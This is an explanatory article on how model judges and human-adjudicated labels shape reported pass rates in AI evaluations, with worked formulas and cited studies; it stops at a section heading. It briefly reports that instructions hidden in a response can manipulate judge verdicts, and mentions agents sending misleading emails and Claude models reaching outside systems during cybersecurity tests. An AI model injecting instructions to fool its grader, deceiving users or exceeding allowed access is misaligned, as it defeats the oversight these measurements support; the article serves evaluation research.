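# Model-judged and human-adjudicated labels in AI evaluation: how the judge affects reported pass rates

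## What a pass rate is made of: responses, rubrics, judges and adjudicators

A pass rate is the share of an AI system's responses to a fixed set of tasks that count as acceptable. Researchers use pass rates to compare large language models (LLMs, programs that generate text from text), and companies use them to decide whether a new version is ready for release. A benchmark is a set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Each response gets a label, usually pass or fail. The label for an arithmetic problem depends only on whether the answer is correct, but a person or a program has to decide whether medical advice or a legal opinion is acceptable. Since 2023, another language model, called the judge, has often made that decision.

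### From one response to the published number

In one task from a hypothetical benchmark of medication questions, a user on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. The tested system responds, "Best not. The two don't mix well, and a pharmacist can suggest another painkiller." The benchmark's software stores this response, a grader labels it, and the software averages the labels over all tasks. The average then goes into a paper or a release announcement.

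A label depends on the grader, but also on the people who wrote the rubric and the code that reads the judge's output. The rubric's author sets the written criteria for passing, such as how explicit a warning has to be. The code has to find the verdict in the judge's output, and its programmer chooses what happens if there is none. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the software retries any verdict that breaks the required format and reports an evaluation failure if it still cannot parse the result. Counting those cases as fails, or dropping them without reporting it, could give a different pass rate from the same responses and the same judge.

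A pass rate also depends on what the grader looks at. For an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome. The agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that sees only the agent's text would pass it even if it had booked nothing.

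### Four ways to label a response

Automatic checks are the cheapest way to label responses. A unit test runs the code that the tested system wrote and compares its behaviour with what the task requires. An exact-match script compares a short answer with a stored string, and a proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. These checks need no judgement at the time of labelling, but writing them does, and that judgement can be wrong. Anthropic recounts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark whose instructions set a lower target score than the grading code required. This put models that followed the instructions at a disadvantage to models that ignored them.

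Comparing a response with a reference answer only sometimes requires judgement. A script can do it if the reference is a number or a name. If the reference is a paragraph, a judge has to make a narrow judgement about whether two differently worded texts mean the same thing.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, defines a rubric as a grading framework, developed with domain experts, that sets discrete levels and explicit criteria for each. A pass/fail rubric, which has two levels, might require a response to the warfarin task to (a) warn of a raised risk of bleeding and (b) send the user to a doctor or pharmacist. Criterion (b) is easy to judge here, but for (a) the judge has to decide whether "don't mix well" counts as a warning about bleeding. More careful wording of the criterion will change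 which cases are borderline but won't eliminate them. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on real students' mathematics, lists logical validity, missing steps and partial credit among the things a grader of single solutions must get right.

Choosing the better of two responses also takes judgement, but it doesn't require a fixed standard. It produces a win rate, and a response can win even when both are dangerous. People seem to find this easier than scoring each response against a rubric. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade legal answers, describes a comparison in which attorneys' pairwise choices recovered the order of the answers' levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. A GPT-5.4 grader also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared pairs than when it used the rubric. Pass rates on open-ended work therefore tend to depend on rubric scoring,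 which seems to be the harder task.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that automatic checks were still the norm. Exact matching was used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks, a model judge by 17.1% and human ratings by 13.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Relying on automatic checks also encourages benchmark designers to choose tasks that a script can score.

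### What a model judge is

A model judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt that sets it to labelling. For the warfarin task the prompt could read:

> Mark the response below against the rubric. The user takes warfarin and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. Rubric: pass only if the response warns of a raised risk of bleeding and advises speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. Response to mark: "Best not. The two don't mix well, and a pharmacist can suggest another painkiller." Write one sentence of reasoning, then a JSON object whose "verdict" field is PASS or FAIL.

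The judge might write that the response refers the user to a pharmacist but doesn't mention bleeding, followed by `{"verdict": "FAIL"}`. The benchmark's code extracts only the verdict and records a fail. Without any malfunction, a different judge, or the same one on a second run, might accept "don't mix well" as a sufficient warning and return PASS.

The judge receives the instructions, rubric and response as one text and generates a continuation, so any part of that text can affect the verdict. The model version and the settings that control randomness can also affect it. The judge configuration consists of the model version, prompt, rubric, worked examples, sampling settings and the code that reads the verdict. Someone can also manipulate the verdict by hiding instructions in the response. *SoK* cites tests in which such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time, on average, across rubric-based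 graders.

Judge designs vary. The judge in *BenGER* receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate solution, but not the identity of the candidate's author, and scores ten dimensions from correctness of result to terminology. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each dimension and letting judges answer "Unknown" when they have too little information. Evaluators then have a third label besides pass and fail, and must decide how to count it in the pass rate.

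### Why judges spread, and what MT-Bench measured

Much of the appeal of model judges is that they are cheaper and faster than human graders. RAND, a research organisation, describes expert grading as expensive and slow enough to limit evaluation at scale. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many questions with a slightly weaker automated signal over fewer questions graded by people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their labellers $20 for 20 questions. At that rate, three labels on each of 1,000 responses would cost $3,000 for each new model.

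The same paper supplied the evidence that made model judges credible. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose the better of two answers or call a tie. GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, judged the same answers. It agreed with a human's choice 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two humans.

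Those percentages exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, which left 859 of 1,343 votes on first-turn questions. With the excluded votes included, agreement between GPT-4 and humans was 66%, compared with 63% between humans. Agreement also depended on which models were being compared. It was about 70% for closely matched pairs and nearly 100% when one model was far better.

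A bigger limitation for pass rates is that all of these results concern the order of answers. GPT-4 also scored single answers out of 10, and when those scores were converted into pairwise choices, they also matched human choices 85% of the time. A judge that gave every answer two points too many would have done about as well. That error hardly matters for a ranking, but it could change a large share of the labels when there is a fixed pass mark. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

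*Open Rubric System* (2026) traces a shift from the general-purpose judge of 2023 to judges that apply explicit, fine-grained criteria, mostly in papers from 2025. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) notes that most research on judge reliability still concerns pairwise preference. Current judges are far stronger than GPT-4 was, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many frontier models on rubric items for research and coding agents and still found substantial noise in their verdicts. The 85% from 2023 could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how well a judge applies a rubric today.

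### Raw, majority and adjudicated labels

Testing a judge against people requires choosing which human label to use. Suppose three pharmacists independently mark the warfarin response fail, fail and pass. These are raw human labels, and a majority vote turns them into a fail. An adjudicated label comes from a fixed procedure in which people label the response independently, then resolve any disagreement and record the reason. Adjudication might also produce a fail, with a note that criterion (a) requires an explicit mention of bleeding, or it might produce a pass if the third pharmacist noticed something the other two missed. A majority vote could not have produced that pass, and it leaves no reasoning to apply to similar responses.

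The choice changes the figures. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 1/3, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two people out of three. Siding with the majority is enough to beat "human agreement". Measured against the majority vote instead, on first-turn questions without ties, GPT-4 scored 85% and individual humans 90%. (The humans had some help, since their own votes counted towards the majority.)

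*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the human label as the truth, on the stated assumption that people do not disagree or that a predefined protocol has resolved their disagreement. An adjudicated label fits that assumption, but a single raw label generally does not. Adjudication sometimes means choosing between two defensible answers. In a Thai bar-exam study described in *SoK*, three examiners split over a point that the grading regulation did not cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 scored in or near the majority reading and none reproduced the minority one, which was also defensible. Those 22 look accurate when compared with the majority vote, but the same verdicts would look wrong if an adjudicator had sided with the minority. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends preserving disagreement on subjective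 tasks and reserving strict adjudication for objective or safety-critical errors. Its examples include medication contraindications, so strict adjudication would apply to the warfarin question.

### Sensitivity, specificity, agreement and kappa

Once adjudicated labels exist, a two-by-two table holds everything about how a judge's pass/fail labels compare with them. Suppose adjudicators and a judge both label 200 responses:

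| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adjudicated: pass** | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| **Adjudicated: fail** | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| **Total** | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly passing responses that the judge passes, here 152/160 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of truly failing responses that the judge fails, here 24/40 = 0.60, so this judge passes two in five bad responses. Both numbers are necessary because a judge that passed everything would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0.55 here, 1 for a perfect judge, and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the true labels.

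Percentage agreement is the share of responses on which the two labels match: (152 + 24)/200 = 88%. That sounds better than it is, since the judge that passes everything would reach 80% on the same sample. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the adjudicators each kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes and fails at random. The judge passes 84% of responses and the adjudicators 80%, so pₑ = 0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.704, and κ = (0.88 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.59. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. A similar correction to the MT-Bench figures, using the paper's chance levels of 50% without ties and 33% with ties, turns 85% agreement without ties into about 0.70 and 66% agreement with ties into about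 0.49.

Agreement and kappa both depend on the mix of passing and failing responses. If the adjudicators had passed 100 responses and failed 100, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have 77.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.55. Neither figure shows whether the judge wrongly passes more responses than it wrongly fails, and the pass rate depends on this.

### When a pass rate moves

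On those 200 responses, the pass rate is 84% by the judge's labels and 80% by the adjudicators', although the tested system is the same. Real gaps can be much larger. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where the stored answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that random variation made some tasks impossible to reproduce exactly. After these problems were fixed and the model was given a less constrained scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent), it scored 95%. Only the scaffold change altered the tested system rather than the grading or the tasks, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell how much each change contributed.

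Using a stronger judge does not correct a faulty scoring criterion. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a study of AI agents working in teams, where the scoring treated any incompatible statement as a hallucination, even when an agent was reporting a teammate's error. Three capable judges produced labels with the same problem under the same scoring. Because the error was correlated with the difference under test, it biased the comparison as well as the individual scores.

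The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep scoring criteria, rubrics and graders the same when comparing results. This is hard to do over a benchmark's lifetime because providers retire models, people edit rubrics, and new tasks replace old ones. A change in the pass rate may therefore come from the tested system, the judge, the rubric or the sample.

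## How a judge's errors change the pass rate

A judge raises the reported pass rate by passing responses that should fail and lowers it by failing responses that should pass. The net effect depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity and on the share of the system's responses that should pass. The same judge can therefore overstate one system's pass rate and understate another's, even if it errs equally often on both.

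### The formula

Suppose a system produces 1,000 responses, of which adjudicators would pass 600. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 then labels them all. It passes 570 of the 600 good responses (95%) and 80 of the 400 bad ones (20%). The reported pass rate is therefore 650/1,000 = 65%, although the true rate is 60%.

The general formula follows the same steps. Every response that the judge passes is either truly passing or truly failing. The truly passing ones make up a share of all responses equal to sensitivity × true rate. The truly failing ones make up a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Adding the two gives:

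reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Lee and colleagues start from this equation, as does Fiedler (2026) in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Both build on 1970s work on medical screening, where a test also misses some cases and raises false alarms. The equation gives the average rate, and the rate in a particular sample will be a little above or below it.

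### Where the two kinds of error cancel

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives a simpler form:

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

J is Youden's J, which is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75 for this judge. Its reported rate is always 20% plus three quarters of the true rate:

| True rate | Reported rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | +20 |
| 20% | 35% | +15 |
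| 40% | 50% | +10 |
| 60% | 65% | +5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 |

When 800 of 1,000 responses are good, the judge wrongly fails 5% of the good ones and wrongly passes 20% of the 200 bad ones. That is 40 errors of each kind, so the reported pass rate is the true 80% even though 80 labels are wrong. The judge inflates the pass rate when the true rate is below 80%, because there are more bad responses to pass by mistake, and deflates it when the true rate is above 80%. For any judge that does better than chance, the errors cancel when the true pass rate equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

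Real judges can have cancelling points near either end of the scale. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges had a sensitivity above 96% but a specificity below 25%, so they accepted at least three in four pieces of bad feedback. A judge with exactly those values has a cancelling point of about 95%. Human experts had accepted between 86.5% and 95.4% of the feedback from six of the models. For the weakest of the six, the formula gives a pass rate of 93% with this judge, almost seven points too high. For a system with a true rate of 92.8%, it gives 94.5%, less than two points too high, because there is less bad feedback for the judge to accept by mistake.

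A judge can be better at telling good responses from bad ones and still give a less accurate pass rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 14 judges at catching bad feedback, with a specificity of 53.5%, but it had the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. Its J of 0.37 is well above the more typical judge's 0.21. But for the system whose true rate is 92.8%, the formula gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reported rate of about 81%, a much larger error than the more typical judge's.

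A strict judge's errors cancel out only at a low true pass rate. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a judge's labels for GPT-4o's answers with human labels. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge 62.1%, partly because the judge rejected answers that were factually consistent but underspecified. The comparison implies a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. With those error rates, the errors cancel out at a true pass rate of about 18%, so this judge would understate the pass rate of almost any usable system.

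### Why 90% agreement leaves the pass rate open

The judge in *Beyond Case Law* agreed with the humans on 88.3% of answers and put the pass rate 10 points too low. The judge in the earlier table of 200 responses agreed with the adjudicators on 88% and put it 4 points too high. The pass rates can be off by different amounts despite similar agreement because agreement depends on the total number of wrong passes and wrong fails, while the error in the pass rate depends on the difference between them.

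Two hypothetical judges make this clearer. Both label 1,000 responses with a true pass rate of 60%, and both agree with the adjudicators on 900:

| | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Agreement | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 100 | 0 | 90% | 70% |
| Strict judge | 0 | 100 | 90% | 50% |

A third judge with 50 errors of each kind would also have 90% agreement and would report exactly 60%.

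Cohen's kappa is usually much lower than raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found gaps of 34 to 41 points between the two measures. But the lenient judge above and the strict one have nearly the same kappa (0.78 and 0.80), even though their pass rates are 20 points apart.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of responses, its pass rate can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. The error reaches that size when the judge's mistakes are all wrong passes or all wrong fails, which requires enough bad or good responses, respectively. With 90% agreement, one system could gain 10 points and another lose 10, so only a true gap of more than 20 points would guarantee the right order. Leading models often differ by only a few points.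 Without further assumptions, guaranteeing the right order for two models 2 points apart would require more than 99% agreement on each.

That is a worst case, but some judges come close to it. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, had several models label responses as violations or not. One judge, Fanar, missed violations about 14 times as often as it wrongly flagged compliant responses. At 90% agreement, that imbalance would move the pass rate by almost 9 of the possible 10 points. ChatGPT, in contrast, flagged too many responses. The balance of errors can also change while accuracy stays the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a more detailed prompt left accuracy at about 96% but cut the share of errors that were lenient from 81% to 52%.

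### Why more test items or more judges don't remove the bias

The error bar that usually accompanies a pass rate covers only the luck of the draw, meaning which tasks happened to be in the sample. It shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, while the judge's bias stays the same size. For the judge that reports 65% when the true rate is 60%, a typical run would give these 95% intervals:

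| Responses | Interval around 65% | Contains 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% to 74% | yes |
| 1,000 | 62% to 68% | no |
| 10,000 | 64% to 66% | no |

The small test's margin of error is wide enough to include the true pass rate. The large test gives a precise estimate of the share of responses that this judge would pass, which differs from the true pass rate.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They drew 1,000 responses at each of 21 true pass rates and repeated this 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions, but the interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few of the 21 rates.

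Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same items, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge. The paper also cites an analysis by the team behind Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. When all twelve judges in that analysis chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that gap must come from differences in taste between voters, but agreement among judges is still no guarantee that a human would agree. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of the 14 judges had a specificity of only 19.2%. Removing the bias requires human labels, because there is no other way to measure how often the judge errs in each direction.

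### What happens to the gap between two systems

A common defence of judged pass rates is that the bias affects every system and so drops out of comparisons. This is partly true if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems. In the simpler form of the formula, the first term is then the same for both and disappears on subtraction:

reported gap = J × true gap

With the judge from the first example, true pass rates of 60% and 40% are reported as 65% and 50%. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive the same result and argue that J is therefore the right measure for choosing a judge to compare systems. A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. With a J of 0.75, the evaluator needs about 1.8 times as many responses to detect the difference as with perfect labels.

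If the judge errs more on one system than on the other, the reported gap between them can shrink, reverse or grow. Suppose the weaker system's bad answers are unusually persuasive, and the judge's specificity on them is 0.50 instead of 0.80. The weaker system's reported pass rate rises from 50% to 68%, above the better system's 65%. If its bad answers are instead easy to spot and specificity is 0.95, its reported rate is 41%, and the true 20-point gap is reported as 24 points.

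Fiedler found shrinkage, growth and reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two larger models then judged the reasoning with the final answer letter removed. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points:

| Subject | True lead | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
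|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. That difference in sensitivity turned Gemma 3's real lead into a large deficit, with a 95% interval of −17.3 to −7.9 that excluded the true difference. The two comparisons that came out right did so by luck. In law, Mistral Large gave both models pass rates of about 70% when their true rates were 33% and 31%, and the two errors happened to cancel.

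The set-up probably exaggerates the problem, because the true label depended only on the final letter, so a judge that rejected bad reasoning behind a correct letter counted as wrong. Still, the two models had similar true scores in all four subjects, and a reader could not have told from the judged scores alone which comparisons to distrust.

A judge's errors can depend on which model it is grading. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used each judge's own answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key. The judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, because models often make the same mistakes and a judge marks a shared mistake as correct. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The judges also deflated the scores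 of more accurate models, since a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as an error. Some judges inflated the scores of models from their own provider by an especially large amount.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can reverse a ranking when models share its errors. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, so its true score is 85. It shares the judge's wrong answer on the other 15, so the judge gives it 95. Model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, so its true score is 95, but it shares only 5 of the judge's wrong answers and the judge gives it 85. A rubric or reference answer can prevent this, because the judge no longer has to rely on its own solution.

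Large true differences between models usually remain visible despite the judge's errors. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites work on ranking texts in which judges disagreed mostly about pairs of similar quality, which limited the damage to the overall order. Close comparisons are most at risk, and a new model's lead over its predecessor is often small.

### Rare behaviour

Safety tests often measure how frequently a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its user. In these tests the judge flags misconduct, so sensitivity is the share of transcripts with misconduct that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it doesn't flag.

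Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. It flags 95 of the 100 bad transcripts and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 clean ones. The reported rate is 293/10,000, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. About two thirds of the flags (198 of 293) are false. The judge would need a specificity of about 0.99 for even half of its flags to be correct.

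This judge has a J of 0.93, so it nearly preserves differences in percentage points. It distorts ratios, though, because it would report a 2% misconduct rate even for a model with no misconduct. If developers halve the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.5%, and a successful fix looks like a minor improvement.

Collot and colleagues give a real example with 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were safety violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations with a specificity of 0.85. It flagged 19.6% of the responses, and only a third of its flags were correct. A second judge caught 57% with a specificity of 0.92 and flagged 11.6%. They prefer the first judge because its Youden's J is higher, 0.61 against 0.49. That is sound advice for comparing models, but the second judge is the better choice for reporting a violation rate because its figure is much closer to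 the actual one.

A judge's misses can outnumber its false flags, which makes the reported rate too low. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured how often AI agents running businesses sent misleading or otherwise misaligned emails. The main judge put the rate at 12.6%, but all three judges in the study found less misconduct than the human labellers did. A judge can also underreport when the true rate is much lower, if it rarely makes false flags. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.999 would report a true rate of 1% as 0.8%.

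Rare behaviours are harder to measure without a model judge. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of labelled runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Collecting about 100 true cases takes 10,000 runs at a failure rate of 1%, but a million at 0.01%. Few evaluators could pay people to read a million transcripts. But in those million runs, a judge with a specificity of 0.98 would produce about 20,000 false flags along with the 100 true cases.

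Anthropic ran a search of this kind in 2026, after its Claude models had reached real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Even with a specificity of 0.9999, the judge would have raised around 900 false alarms among that many harmless transcripts, so a search this large needs a further check on whatever the judge flags. Finding all four known incidents is also weak evidence about sensitivity, since a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

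## When human labels are stronger evidence, and when they are not

The error rates in the previous section all assume that the human label is correct. This assumption is easier to accept when an examination board overrules a model judge than when two doctors label the same response differently. Human labels are the better evidence on most open-ended tasks if the labellers have the necessary expertise and someone resolves their disagreements.

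### Why expert judgement sets the standard

A legal opinion is acceptable if competent lawyers would accept it. A pass rate for legal drafting is therefore a claim about what those lawyers would decide, and a model judge's labels are a proxy for their decisions. Evaluators have to validate those labels against the experts' and, when the two differ, presume that the judge is wrong. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes one such procedure. Senior experts write the standards, a largely separate pool of specialists applies them to sample responses, and a senior expert settles disagreements. The developers then calibrate a judge against the resulting labels.

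Experts can also assess things that an automatic check leaves out. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 graders, all former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, labeled 5,062 proofs by six language models. Some of the problems had a final answer that a script could check. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about equally well on those answers, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%.

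Another argument for human labels is that people's mistakes are more scattered than a model judge's. A judge applies the same configuration to every response, so a blind spot affects all of them. Dekoninck and colleagues had about 10% of the proofs graded by two people, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If graders err independently and equally often, each is wrong on about 5% of proofs, and two labels plus a third person to settle disagreements would be wrong on only about 0.7%. The real figure is probably higher, because most disagreements arose when one grader overlooked an error in the proof, and two people can easily overlook the same subtle error.

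Some judges also favour models from their own provider, as Kim and colleagues found. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the human graders of olympiad solutions but showed the same bias towards OpenAI's models. Models don't always judge their own work more accurately or obviously favour it. Three of the four models that both wrote and judged proofs for Dekoninck and colleagues were least accurate when judging their own proofs, and o3 labelled only 76.9% of its own correctly.

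Another expert can check and contest the reason recorded with a human-adjudicated label. A model judge can also write reasons, but they may be too superficial to expose its mistakes, as happened in a Polish legal exam.

### The Polish exam

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from the facts of a case. The official examining committee marked the models' drafts by the standards it uses for human candidates. GPT-4o then marked the same drafts, with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

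| Author of the draft | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass rate was 0% according to the committee and 100% according to the judge, GPT-4o. GPT-4o also missed most of the difference in quality between the drafts, scoring the best and worst 5 points apart when the committee scored them 29 points apart. Their scores were closest on style and language, where the committee gave the three drafts 7, 7 and 3 points out of 10 and GPT-4o gave each an 8.

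The committee's reasons make its marks more convincing. It found citations of articles that don't exist, a panel with the wrong number of members, and a legal issue in GPT-4.1's draft that the case did not raise. Anyone with the statute and the case file can check these objections. GPT-4o's feedback dealt mostly with surface features. The drafts were polished enough that even the committee thought them legally sound until it read them closely.

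Three drafts are too few to estimate an error rate, and GPT-4o was already an old model by 2025. The committee also gave each draft one joint score, so we can't tell how much its members disagreed. But a gap of 51 to 77 points is too large to attribute to ordinary differences between examiners.

### Olympiad proofs

Mathematical proofs are a stricter test of the argument because experts usually agree about them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors designed to lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Their grades were identical on 58% of the solutions and within one point on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small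 ones, was 0.76.

All the judges scored below 0.70 against the human grades, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best reached 0.53. The judges also leaned in different directions. With one standard prompt and a majority vote over 16 runs, the average error was:

| Judge | Average error on the 0–7 scale |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.38 |
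| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.62 |

The average difference between the two experts was 0.08 points. Voting over repeated runs did little to remove the leniency, because the runs shared it. Gemini's error was +1.35 on a single run and +1.38 after the vote. These four models are no longer the strongest available, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Dekoninck and colleagues give the best evidence that a model judge can be nearly as accurate as a single human grader. On 292 proofs labeled correct or incorrect, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% agreement between two people. If errors are again assumed to be independent, a single human grader was wrong on about 5% of proofs and GPT-5 on about 6%. Because of the errors in the human labels, even a perfect judge would have matched only about 95% of them. GPT-4.1 matched only 61.4% on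 the same test, so the result doesn't hold for every judge.

It doesn't carry over to every set of proofs either. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) used GPT-5 to judge 48 attempts at the two hard problems of the same olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 passed seven. Its accuracy was still 85%, but it reported a pass rate of 15% when the true rate was zero. Giving it a correct solution or taking a majority of five verdicts did not fix this. In the 292-proof test, more than a third of the proofs were correct, so a smaller share could be wrongly passed.

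### People disagree too

The main objection to human labels is that they can be as unreliable as a model's. The best-known case is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write its 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets each criterion. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on these judgments about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

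*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for the model grader. For each label, F1 combines the share of the grader's uses that matched the physician's with the share of the physician's uses that the grader reproduced. Macro F1 averages the results for "met" and "not met", and 1 means a perfect match. Agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between the model and physicians.

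Other medical studies have found similar results. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites MedHELM, a set of 121 medical tasks, where agreement between a panel of model judges and clinicians was 0.47 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had two physicians label the same responses independently. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. If the benchmark had used only one physician's labels, switching to the other's would have changed about a quarter of them.

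The choice of human label affects the result, as it does on MT-Bench. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that a judge has an easier target than people do if evaluators compare the judge with pooled labels, which are less noisy than one person's labels, but compare people only with each other.

Even a fair comparison shows only that a judge is about as good as one physician. Suppose each physician gives the label a careful panel would reach 87% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two physicians then agree on about 77% of responses. A judge that is also right 87% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with each physician at the same rate. A judge that always matched the panel would agree with each physician on 87%. A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other can therefore still be considerably less accurate than a panel.

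### Where the HealthBench disagreement comes from

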